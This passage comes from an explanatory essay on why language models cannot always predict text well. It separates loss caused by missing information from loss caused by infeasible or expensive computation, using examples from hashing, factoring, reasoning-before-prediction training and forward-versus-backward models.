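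*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes a case in which an efficient program for writing texts also yields efficient predictions. The program is a function from random seeds to texts, and it is monotone if larger seeds give texts later in dictionary order. If the program is monotone, the texts that begin with a given prefix come from one unbroken range of seeds. Two binary searches find the ends of the range, and its width gives the probability of the prefix. Dividing the probability of the prefix plus one more token by the probability of the prefix alone gives the probability that the token comes next. The program that writes products of primes isn't monotone, since a slightly larger prime can go with a much smaller product. With an efficient monotone program for these texts, the same two searches would factor large numbers.

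Lin, Jaech and colleagues had already made the general point in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). Standard models spend only polynomial time on the next symbol, so they can't represent a distribution in which the next symbol's probability takes longer than that to compute. More training data or computation doesn't help unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. One alternative, a model with hidden variables, could choose the primes first and then write the sentence, but it could no longer efficiently compute the probability of a given text, which log loss requires.

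*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adapts this work into a theorem with a short proof. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them. In the proof, a fast model writes a puzzle of this kind followed by a random attempt at a solution, and a fast filter keeps only the texts with a correct solution. A token-by-token model with exactly the filtered distribution would give a puzzle a positive probability if and only if the puzzle had a solution. If that model were also fast, it would provide a fast way to tell whether any given puzzle is solvable, which the conjecture rules out.

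Kim and colleagues' theorem is about matching the distribution exactly, and it would hold even if only a few rare puzzles were hard. A model could therefore fail to match the distribution exactly and still have a very low average loss. The factoring example doesn't have this weakness, because it rests on an assumption about randomly chosen primes.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem shows that minimising next-token loss over recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, can produce a model whose output no small network can reliably tell from real text by examining k tokens at a time. If the text gives a number m followed by its two prime factors, a small network can multiply the factors and compare the result with m, so a model that passed this test would have to factor m. This is consistent with the paper's appendix because the model's size grows only polynomially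 with k, but its running time can grow exponentially or faster, which leaves time to try every possible factor. A program that searches by brute force can be very short, so limiting a predictor's size does not make its computation feasible.

### What "infeasible" rests on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, which has been an open question since the 1970s. P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that one-way functions exist, because the hard problems might be hard only on unusual inputs, and cryptography needs problems that are hard on random ones. The assumptions about particular functions are separate, so a fast method of factoring would make it feasible to predict the factors of a printed product but could leave hashes as hard to reverse as before.

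The definitions are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as n grows without limit. They can't be about a single input length, because a large enough table of answers would invert the function at any fixed length. So they don't imply anything about 256-bit hashes or 600-digit products in particular. Evidence of their difficulty comes from how far people have got in trying to invert the hashes and factor the products.

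The public record of such attempts at factoring uses challenge numbers named after RSA, an encryption system whose security depends on factoring being hard. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) credits Eric Lu with factoring RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits), on 3 September 2026. The previous record dated from February 2020, when a team factored RSA-250 with free software and several computer clusters. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the same team had factored a 795-bit number in December 2019, and current practice called for RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. The record has risen by 67 bits in almost seven years. A 600-digit product, at about 1,990 bits, is far beyond the record.

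Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, which an attacker has to break by trying keys one by one. On that scale, searching for a 128-bit key takes about 18 quadrillion (2^54) times as much work as Lu's factorisation. The comparison is rough, but faster hardware alone is unlikely to close such a wide gap. A better algorithm could, though nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

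Training text can also supply an answer that a predictor couldn't compute. Both factors of RSA-260 are now public, so a model trained on a page that lists them could complete "RSA-260 =" from memory. Memorizing them doesn't help with a new product of two primes of the same size, which is still about as hard to factor as RSA-260 was.

Whether a computation is infeasible depends on the kind of computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time, so Cao and Vempala's assumption applies only to conventional machines. Even a polynomial-time calculation can be infeasible in practice, such as one that takes n^10 steps when n is a few thousand. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have also studied narrower gaps in difficulty, such as functions that are easy to compute but take quadratic time to invert, or that are hard to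 invert only for circuits of limited depth. They suggest that such gaps may matter for language models, which perform a limited number of sequential steps for each token.

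## Computation that is feasible but expensive

A schoolchild can multiply 738 by 465 on paper in a minute or two. A small language model that has to print the product straight after the equals sign often gets some digits wrong, although the context determines all six. The model incurs loss on those digits because working them out takes more computation than it performs.

A predictor's computation budget consists of the operations, serial steps and parameters that it can use on one token. Let L_B be the lowest average loss that any predictor with the model's budget could reach on some kind of token, and let L_F be the lowest that any predictor people could build would reach. If H is the conditional entropy, then

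loss = H + (L_F − H) + (L_B − L_F) + (loss − L_B)

The loss has four parts. H is due to missing information, and L_F − H is due to infeasible computation. A bigger budget would remove L_B − L_F, and loss − L_B exists because training didn't find the best predictor that fits the budget. The last two parts count as expensive computation, since people could remove them by spending more on each prediction or on training. For the six digits, H and L_F are both zero, so expensive computation accounts for the whole loss. L_F generally has no fixed value, because the largest feasible budget grows with hardware and money.

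### Where expensive becomes infeasible

The two computational barriers can occur a few characters apart. Suppose a text gives the hash of 16 random bytes and then the bytes themselves. When a predictor reaches the last byte, it has already seen the other fifteen, so it can try all 256 values, hash each complete string and keep the value whose hash matches. One byte earlier, two bytes are unknown and there are 65,536 combinations to try. At the first byte there are 2^128. The table assumes the same imaginary machine as before, which computes a trillion hashes per second.

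| Byte to predict | Unknown bytes | Trials | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th (last) | 1 | 256 | under a billionth of a second |
| 15th | 2 | 65,536 | under a ten-millionth of a second |
| 12th | 5 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 seconds |
| 10th | 7 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 9th | 8 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| 8th | 9 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 150 years |
| 1st | 16 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^19 years |

The conditional entropy of every byte is practically zero, and the same method would find any of them with a different number of trials. A predictor that can run 2^40 trials per token, which takes about a second on this machine, loses 8 bits on each of the first eleven bytes. At the twelfth it finds all five remaining bytes together, so its total loss is 88 bits. Multiplying the number of trials by 256 lets it find the remaining bytes one position earlier and saves another 8 bits. The computing time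 soon becomes impractical, reaching 150 machine-years for the eighth byte and about 38,000 for the seventh.

### Operations, serial steps, parameters and training

Counting trials is a crude way to measure computation, because a neural network can run short of several resources. Finzi and colleagues use the common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 140 billion operations per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, needs a few thousand simple operations for a short input. Trying every value of the last byte would therefore take about a million operations, and trying every value of the last three bytes would take about 50 billion. If operations were the only limit, the model could do a three-byte search on every token.

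The number of serial steps is a tighter limit. A step is serial if it can't begin until the one before it has finished. SHA-256 has 64 rounds, each of which uses the result of the previous round and includes several additions that depend on one another. Large language models have about a hundred layers, so a single hash could use up most or all of a model's depth, although the comparison is loose because a layer and a round do different kinds of work. The trials don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, and millions of them need hardly more depth than one.

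A model's parameter count limits how many facts and methods it can hold. A circuit for SHA-256 would take up parameters that could otherwise store birthdays or spelling rules, and it would help only on very rare tokens. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that humans and GPTs both face a problem of "cognitive economy", meaning how best to use limited resources to reduce prediction error. He thought that a smart but limited mind would probably not devote much capacity to modelling someone's list of random numbers.

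The Chinchilla formula roughly estimates how a language model's loss falls with more parameters and training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula's term for limited parameters adds 0.08 nats per token to the loss, and its term for limited training text adds 0.16. Halving the 0.08 takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the 0.16 takes about 12 times as much text.

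Training can also be too short to find a method that would easily fit in the network. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute the parity of 50 bits in six rounds by combining them in pairs. This is hard to learn from examples because a method that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that transformers, the standard networks for language modelling, failed at this task on new strings when they were trained only on next-token prediction and saw few long demonstrations. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting the final token right, improved their predictions without making the networks bigger.

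### One pass through the network

An author may spend a morning revising one sentence through drafts that readers never see, but a model predicts each token of the finished sentence in a single pass through its layers. At each position, a layer combines the results of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. The longest chain of dependent calculations therefore has one step per layer. Making the layers wider adds parallel calculations but doesn't lengthen the chain.

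A long context adds operations but doesn't lengthen the chain of sequential steps leading to a prediction. The model computes something at every token it processes, and later positions can use the results, but results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. A 100-layer model that has processed an entire novel still has at most 100 layers between any word of the novel and its next prediction.

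Some long calculations can be done in few serial steps. For example, a network can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Other calculations seem to need many serial steps. If a program hashes a string, then hashes the result, and continues until it has done a thousand hashes, there is no known way to get the final value without doing them all in order, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

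A model can get around the limit on serial computation per token by writing out its reasoning. When it writes an intermediate result as a token, that token enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and the calculation continues from there. If a 100-layer model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, it can do up to 100,000 layers of serial work. Text written by someone else helps in this way only if it contains the intermediate results, as a worked solution does and a polished paragraph usually doesn't.

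*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. When a model had to give the answer immediately, it was about as uncertain as it was about the next token of ordinary Wikipedia text. Its average uncertainty per token was much lower on solutions that people had written out step by step. The question determines the answer in both cases, so a token can look as unpredictable as ordinary prose even when the only obstacle is computation.

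### Inferring what the author already knew

Finzi and colleagues quote an example that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in 2019. A model reads a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. Sutskever argued that if the model can predict the name, it must have worked out from the evidence who committed the murder. The author did not need to make that inference, because she could choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit.

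With six equally likely suspects, a predictor that ignores the clues has a loss of 2.6 bits on the name. If the clues rule out everyone but the culprit, all of that loss comes from feasible but lengthy computation that the predictor didn't do. It could have avoided the loss by reconstructing where everyone was on the evening of the murder and finding the false alibi. If two suspects fit the clues equally well, 1 bit of the loss is due to missing information, which no computation can recover. Sutskever's argument also has a gap, because a model can predict the name without solving the case. It may have learned that the most obvious suspect in a detective story is rarely guilty, or its training text may have included a review that revealed the ending.

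The rule 30 experiment, in which a model predicts the final row of cells without seeing h of the starting cells, is a version of this problem. The unseen cells are like the culprit's identity, and the cells of the final row are like clues that arrive one at a time.

With h = 2, there are four possible starting rows. An ideal predictor applies the rule to all four and gets four candidates for the final row. If three of the candidates begin with a 1, it gives 1 a probability of 3/4. If the first cell is a 1, it drops the candidate that begins with a 0 and predicts the next cell from the remaining three. Once only one candidate is left, it predicts the remaining cells with certainty. If the four candidates differ, the probabilities it gives to the actual cells multiply to 1/4 whichever candidate is correct, so the total loss is exactly 2 bits.

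Any loss above the h bits of missing information is computational. After four steps of the rule, each cell depends on nine starting cells, so removing five neighbouring cells affects up to thirteen cells of the final row. A predictor that guessed all thirteen could incur a loss of 13 bits, of which 8 would be avoidable because only five bits are missing.

Finzi and colleagues tested values of h from 0 to 5 with a three-layer network. They trained it for 20,000 steps on batches of 1,536 examples. The total of about 31 million examples is less than 1% of the 4.3 billion possible starting rows, so the network couldn't have memorized the rows.

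The network was the same size for every h, so a prediction took as much computation with one cell removed as with five. But the training needed to find the method grew exponentially with h. Loss curves can't confirm that the network carries all 2^h candidates in parallel. For much larger h, such a search would also need more operations than one pass allows, as it does for the early bytes of a hashed string.

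Inferring hidden information takes less computation when the process that generated the text is easier to reverse. In another of their experiments, a random table gave the probability of each of eight symbols following each of the others. The model saw the table with some columns removed, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the complete table. A predictor can estimate the missing probabilities by counting which symbols have followed which. A three-layer network learned to do this within 3,000 training steps, and its loss came close to the theoretical minimum. The program that generated the sequences did not need to count, because it had the whole table. A fair detective story is probably more like the table than like rule 30, since its author wants readers to be able to solve it.

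### Models that reason before they predict

If one pass through the network is too short to predict some tokens well, a model should predict them better after writing out its own reasoning. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in principle, such reasoning gives no advantage over an optimal language model. The model writes its reasoning from the same context and parameters, so any improvement in the average loss must come from reducing the divergence term.

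Their method had Mistral 7B, an open model, write a short thought after every token of ordinary web text. A small added network weighted the prediction made with the thought against the one made without it. This limited the harm early in training, when the thoughts still made predictions worse. Training made a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the next few tokens more than other thoughts at the same place did. Scoring several tokens made the reward depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what followed.

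Zelikman and colleagues report that the thoughts disproportionately helped with hard-to-predict tokens. Without specific training for either test, the model also improved from 5.9% to 10.9% accuracy on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Longer thoughts gave larger gains.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already had some training in reasoning, and gave it passages from competition mathematics problems and their solutions. For each passage, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what came next. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it matched the real text exactly and ended at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They used a smaller model to filter easily predicted tokens out of the training data.

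*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added serial steps without written words. The experiments used Ouro, a family of looped models that pass their internal results through the same layers up to four times before predicting a token. Looping lengthens the chain of calculations without adding parameters, and a learned gate can stop it early. The training method rewarded each loop for raising the probability of the correct token and penalized unnecessary loops.

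Both teams tested their models on 200 held-out mathematics problems with solutions and grouped the tokens by the entropy of a model's predictions. The easy group has entropy above 0.5, the medium group above 1.0 and the hard group above 1.5, so even the easy group leaves out the most predictable tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the model's top guess was correct.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Reported by |
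|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 | Dong and colleagues |
| Same model, reasoning first, no training for this task | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Dong and colleagues |
| Same model, reasoning first, after training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 | Dong and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct prediction | 47.5 | 32.2 | 19.2 | Tang and colleagues |
| Same model, reasoning first, no training for this task | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 | Tang and colleagues |
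| Ouro-2.6B, four loops | 74.3 | 57.2 | 34.5 | Tang and colleagues |
| Same model, four loops, after training | 76.9 | 61.2 | 38.1 | Tang and colleagues |
| Same model, early stopping, after training | 76.1 | 60.2 | 37.2 | Tang and colleagues |

Without training on this task, reasoning made predictions much worse, probably because the models had learned to reason towards the solution of a problem, which is a different skill from predicting how a text continues. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than direct prediction in every group and about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted directly. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the additional training. The figures for Ouro and Qwen3 are also hard to compare, because the Ouro groups depend on Ouro's own uncertainty and may contain different tokens.

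Further training partly replaced serial steps in Ouro. With early stopping, the original 2.6-billion-parameter model averaged 3.5 loops on hard tokens. After further training it averaged 2.3, yet it got more of them right than the original model did with all four loops. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), a successor to *Quiet-STaR*, also aims to replace serial steps with training, moving the model in stages from written thoughts back to ordinary prediction in one pass. If a model can learn to do without its thoughts, some of what they contributed must always have been computable in one pass.

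Medium-difficulty tokens gained the most in percentage points. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on easy tokens, 4.1 on medium and 3.3 on hard, and Ouro with four loops gained 2.6, 4.0 and 3.6. Relative to the original accuracy, hard tokens gained the most, by 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 10% for Ouro. A token can be hard because predicting it takes a long calculation or because the author had a free choice, and reasoning can remove only the loss from the calculation. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the model must continue a mathematics lesson after the words "we can go over some". Its candidates include "examples", "steps" and "methods", which are all reasonable, and the text so far may not be enough to determine which one the author wrote.

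*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes a related objection, calling the reward for matching the next token a pseudo-reward because a text usually has many valid continuations. When information is missing, whether the model receives a reward of 1 or 0 depends partly on luck. This reward also encourages the model to find the single most likely token, whereas log loss rewards accurate probabilities for all tokens.

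Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this problem by measuring the value of a thought directly in log loss:

reward = log p(token | context, thought) − log p₀(token | context)

Here p₀ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without first generating a thought. The reward, averaged over the true distribution of next tokens, equals the reduction in expected loss. A correct guess receives little reward if the copy already gave it a high probability, and a thought that makes the model overconfident has a negative reward on average. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also prove that scoring one thought at a time never overstates the benefit of thinking, because a predictor that averaged its probabilities over many thoughts would have a loss at least as low as the average loss of the individual thoughts.

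They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way on several kinds of text. After training on 170 million tokens from general web pages, its average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 34.2% to 42.1%. This improvement required long thoughts. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average score was only 11.5%, far below the original model's. A limit of 2,048 tokens gave 42.2%, and doubling that made almost no difference. These scores show that practice at predicting web text can improve reasoning on other tasks, but they don't measure how much the loss on web text fell.

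The method also takes a lot of computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded thoughts at only one randomly chosen token per document, but training on 170 million tokens still used as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion. On a collection of reasoning material, with equal computation, the model that practised thinking scored 43.4%, against 38.0% for ordinary training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) proposes another way to limit the thinking, with one short thought before each chunk of text and one after it.

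*Thoughtbubbles* (2025) provides more direct evidence about ordinary text. Its design adds parallel computation inside the network instead of written thoughts. A version with 319 million parameters had a lower loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, than a standard model with 772 million. The design also had the lowest loss in comparisons at equal parameter counts and at equal computation. Some of the loss that standard models of this size have on web text is therefore due to neither missing information nor infeasible computation.

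Extra reasoning doesn't always help, even in models with extensive training in it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on artificial sequences with a hidden structure, such as a line, that the models had to infer. Switching off written reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash often improved its next-token predictions drastically. One speculative explanation in the paper is that the model had already inferred the structure internally and its written reasoning introduced mistakes. Users can't switch reasoning off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but limiting it to 128 tokens often made that model's predictions worse.

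## The order of a text and where its difficulty falls

Suppose a company publishes one of 1,024 equally likely reports, along with a summary that takes one of 16 equally common values. The report determines the summary, and each summary fits 64 reports. If the report comes first, an ideal predictor's log loss is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits on the report and 0 bits on the summary. If the summary comes first, the loss is log₂ 16 = 4 bits on the summary and log₂ 64 = 6 bits on the report.

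The total is 10 bits in either order, but the order changes the barrier to predicting the summary. A predictor that has seen the report only has to condense it, which takes computation, but one that hasn't seen it lacks the information, and no amount of computation will bring its average loss on the summary below 4 bits.

### The chain rule

The totals agree because of the chain rule for entropy:

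H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

The rule holds because the probability of any pair can be written as either p(x) p(y | x) or p(y) p(x | y). An ideal predictor therefore has the same total loss in both orders on every text, not only on average. The rule also holds if the report only partly determines the summary. For example, if the summary's author chooses between two equally likely wordings, the losses are 10 + 1 = 11 bits with the report first and 5 + 6 = 11 bits with the summary first.

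Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove the same result for any fixed ordering of a text's tokens, including shuffled ones. Each token's conditional probability is the probability of the sequence up to and including that token, divided by the probability of the sequence before it. Multiplying these ratios cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the probability of the whole text. The comparison needs a marker at the start of the sequence, from which the predictor can predict the first token. Without it, a forward predictor isn't scored on the text's first token and a backward predictor isn't scored on its last, so their totals cover different tokens.

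Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, show how reading order changes where the loss falls in a text. They take the 81 equations that multiply two digits from 1 to 9 and write the product with two digits, such as 3 × 4 = 12. In forward order, each factor has a loss of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, and the product has none. In backward order, 3 × 4 = 12 begins with the final 2. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so this digit has a loss of 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve products are 12, so the 1 adds 1.10 nats. Those four equations have different second factors, so the 4 adds 1.39 nats, and the 3 then adds nothing. The total is about 4.39 nats in either direction.

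### What the order changes for a limited predictor

The report and its summary share 4 bits of information, which a predictor can save on whichever part it reads second. The possible saving is the same in either order, but the computation required can be very different. The table gives the losses in bits for three predictors, listed in the order in which they read the two parts.

| Predictor | Report first | Summary first |
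|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 + 0 | 4 + 6 |
| Can condense a report but can't work backwards from a summary | 10 + 0 | 4 + 10 |
| Can't do either | 10 + 4 | 4 + 10 |

Predicting a report from its summary is an inversion problem. At each point, the predictor has to work out how many of the reports that match the text so far and fit the summary continue with each possible token. If there were only 1,024 possible reports, it could summarise them all in advance and keep a list. A 1,000-character story with an entropy of about 1 bit per character has about 2^1,000 typical versions, which is too many to list.

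The inversion can still be easy if the summary describes something that affects the report's wording. After "profits fell sharply", a modest model will assign higher probability to words like "loss" and "weak demand" throughout. At the other extreme, the summary could be a checksum, a few digits computed from every character of the report to help detect copying errors. A predictor can't use the checksum for the opening sentences, only near the end, when there are few enough possible endings to try them all, as with the last bytes of a hashed string.

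A lot of published text puts the summary first. A scientific paper opens with its abstract and a news story with its headline, although both depend on what comes after them. When a reader predicts a paper from the beginning, the abstract is hard to predict mostly because the reader lacks the information it summarizes. The rest of the paper then poses an inversion problem, because the reader has to work backward from the summary to the content behind it.

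### A theorem about two orders

Finzi and colleagues prove that the chain rule can fail for predictors with limited computation. Their theorem uses a one-way permutation, a one-way function f that maps the strings of n bits onto themselves, so that every output has exactly one preimage. Let X be a uniformly random string of n bits and let Y = f(X). For every constant c, once n is large enough,

H_poly(Y) + H_poly(X | Y) > H_poly(X) + H_poly(Y | X) + c log₂ n

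The left side is the time-bounded entropy with the output first, and the right side is the same quantity with the input first. Since c can be any number, the gap between the two orders grows faster than any multiple of log n. The Shannon entropy is n bits in either order.

The proof bounds each of the four terms in turn. X and Y are both uniformly random, so the loss on each alone is within a constant of n bits. The loss on Y given X is almost zero, because a program can compute f. The loss on X given Y must exceed c log₂ n, by the sampling argument for one-way functions.

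As with hashes, the actual gap could be much larger than the proof guarantees. If f acts on 128-bit strings and nobody can invert it much faster than by trying every input, a feasible predictor's total loss is 128 bits when the input comes first and nearly 256 bits when the output comes first.

Using a permutation isolates the difficulty of inversion, because with other functions the output may also look more random than it is. A 256-bit hash of a random 128-bit key has an entropy of at most 128 bits, but a predictor that reads the hash first would probably lose about 256 bits on it and then nearly 128 on the key. The total is about 384 bits, three times the loss if the key came first.

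As a corollary, if a single system can predict in both orders and predicts the input-first order almost perfectly, its probabilities must violate Bayes' theorem. For at least one input x, it gives the pair (x, f(x)) a higher probability in one order than in the other, by a factor that grows faster than any power of n. Two predictors that are both as good as their time limits allow may therefore disagree about how likely a text is.

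Finzi and colleagues also tested a small problem of this kind, using eight steps of rule 30 on a ring of cells. When a transformer saw the starting row and predicted the final one, its loss reached the Shannon entropy. When it predicted in the reverse order, its loss stayed above the entropy at all the sizes they report. They also wrote a program for the forward calculation in a language designed to describe what transformers can compute, but no such program is known for the reverse.

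### Products of primes in both directions

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a forward model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, with a backward model, which predicts each token from the tokens after it. The two models had the same design, training data and settings. One could in principle use Bayes' theorem to calculate backward predictions from a forward model, but that requires adding up the probabilities of all the earlier texts that could have led to the visible ending. Luo and colleagues note that this is infeasible for large collections of text, so researchers train a separate model for each direction.

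In Papadopoulos and colleagues' main artificial test, each text lists two primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product. They wrote the product with its digits reversed so that the forward model could start with the units, as people do when multiplying by hand. They also spread the symbols between the numbers over several tokens, which helps models learn such calculations. They trained GPT-2 Medium, which has about 400 million parameters, on 100 million random examples.

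The table gives the loss in nats. The forward model reads the smaller prime p, then the larger prime q, then the product. The backward model reads the product, then q, then p.

| Part of the text | Ideal forward | Forward model | Ideal backward | Backward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

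The ideal total loss is 17.64 nats in both directions. The forward model reached the ideal loss on the primes and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. The backward model's total was about 30 nats (the paper's text gives 30.2, but the figures in its table add up to 29.99). Given both the product and q, this model found p almost every time, which takes only a division.

The model's failures were on the product and on q. Without the product, q has an entropy of 8.98 nats, so the model extracted only 0.57 nats, less than 1 bit, of information about q from the product. It may have done even this without any factoring. A very large product must have two large factors, so the product's size alone is evidence about q. By a rough calculation that treats the primes as smoothly distributed, the size gives about 0.57 nats of information on average, the same amount the model extracted.

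The loss on the product has a similar explanation. A predictor that used only how large such products tend to be, and the fact that they nearly always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, would have a loss of about 21.6 nats. The model's loss was 21.56 nats, so it had apparently learned almost nothing else about which numbers are products of two primes.

Papadopoulos and colleagues connect the difference to the hardness of factoring, and argue that a model able to predict q well would amount to an efficient factoring algorithm. This is reasonable for long primes, but the primes in this experiment have at most five digits. There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, and an ordinary program can try dividing by all of them in a fraction of a second. The barrier in this experiment is therefore a demanding but feasible computation. The experiment shows that a network can fail at an inversion long before it becomes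 infeasible, while a network of the same size does much better on the same texts in the other order.

### Chess games

Chess is a less artificial example. Finzi and colleagues trained models on games from Lichess, an online chess site. In one format, the moves came before the final position. The moves determine the position, so the model only had to keep track of the pieces to predict it. In the other format, the position came first. The model had to predict the whole board before seeing any moves, and then predict moves that would lead to it. For example, if the final board has no white queen, the moves must include its capture.

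With little compute, the two formats gave similar results. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned only surface patterns that both formats share. With more compute, the board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, which measures how much structure the models learned from it. No known theorem shows that inferring the moves is infeasible, so the additional loss is best attributed to the amount of computation required.

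Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on two other tasks. Given a position, the models were about equally good at finding the best next move in chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly more accurate at estimating which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a better internal picture of the board. Some of the advantage may come from practice at using a written position as context, since the moves-first model saw positions only at the end of a text, but that practice gave the board-first model no clear advantage on the puzzles.

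### Forward and backward models of ordinary text

In his 1951 guessing experiments, Shannon had people guess the previous letter of a text as well as the next one. He noted that the entropy must be the same in both directions. People found guessing backwards much harder, but their scores were only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a small difference of the same kind in language models. They trained models of six sizes on English and French web pages, with contexts of 256 tokens. The table gives the loss of each forward model in nats per token, and how much higher or lower the backward model's loss was.

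| Parameters | English, forward | English, backward | French, forward | French, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.599 | −0.33% | 4.525 | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 4.064 | +0.10% | 3.964 | +0.63% |
| 22.0 million | 3.799 | +0.11% | 3.683 | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | 3.416 | +0.26% | 3.293 | +1.64% |
| 162 million | 3.081 | +0.49% | 2.979 | +2.07% |
| 405 million | 2.880 | +0.76% | 2.788 | +2.65% |

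For the largest models, the gap is 0.022 nats per token in English and 0.074 in French. A bigger backward model easily beats a smaller forward one, so direction matters far less than size. But the gap tends to grow as models get bigger, and it also grew when Papadopoulos and colleagues lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens. They conclude that it depends on relationships between distant parts of a text. With the prime products, the gap would also depend on context length, because a forward model whose context is too short can no longer see p when it reaches the product.

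The effect had the same direction in the other languages they tested, which included German, Turkish, Finnish, Vietnamese, Greek and Indonesian. In Vietnamese, the gap was 1.67% with the 405-million-parameter design and 2.81% with a larger one. They also found the effect in two older kinds of network, GRUs and LSTMs, except that the smallest of these did slightly better backwards on English. To check whether the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, caused the effect, they retrained it on text with the characters reversed, and the results hardly changed.

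Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. Luo and colleagues trained 27 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three model sizes, three token orders and three random starting points for each combination. The same passages were easy or hard for the forward and backward models, with correlations above 0.99, but the forward models consistently had lower loss, and the gap again widened with model size. This study replaced an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), which had also found higher losses for backward models but omitted the start marker and used different tokenizers for the two directions.

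Luo and colleagues list the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues among those with flawed methods, partly because it involved retraining the tokenizer. This criticism does little to weaken the main result, since the main comparisons used the same tokens in both directions and the retrained tokenizer was only a check.

*LEDOM* (2025) likewise reports that a language model trained in reverse learned more slowly and ended with a higher training loss than a matching forward model. A possible exception is *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which found Italian harder to learn than a version with every sentence reversed. That experiment reversed sentences separately and inserted marker tokens, so it didn't directly test reading whole texts backwards.

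### Why ordinary text might be easier forwards

The explanation for the gap has to involve what a limited model can compute or learn. Over a whole text, the conditional entropies add up to the same total in both directions, as *LEDOM* acknowledges, so their averages must be equal too. Yet *LEDOM* explains the gap by saying that, on average, a token is more uncertain given the text after it than given the text before it, which can't be right if "uncertain" refers to conditional entropy.

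Papadopoulos and colleagues propose an explanation based on sparsity. They consider artificial texts in which a string of random bits x comes before a string y, and each bit of y is the parity of some of the bits of x. The relationship is sparse if each parity involves only a few bits. The inverse of a sparse relationship is usually less sparse. For example, suppose both strings have 25 bits, the first bit of y copies the first bit of x, and every later bit of y is the parity of two neighbouring bits of x. A forward model needs at most two bits of x to predict each bit of y. A backward model reads y first and then has to predict the last bit of x, which is the parity of all 25 bits of y. It can then get each remaining bit of x from the one it has just seen and a single bit of y.

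They confirmed that models learn sparser relationships more easily. In a second experiment, they trained forward and backward models on a sparse relationship until both had learned it, then changed a few of its entries and trained the models for 400 more steps. With six changes, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. With two changes, the difference was too small to distinguish from random variation.

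They suggest that people can learn or teach a new way of speaking a human language only if it is a sparse change to what they already know. Because people speak and listen forwards, languages would tend to change in ways that are sparse in that direction. The argument is plausible, but the experiments used artificial strings of bits and don't show how sparse the relationships in a real language are. They also don't show whether a backward model of ordinary text is unable to represent the right probabilities or only has more difficulty learning them.

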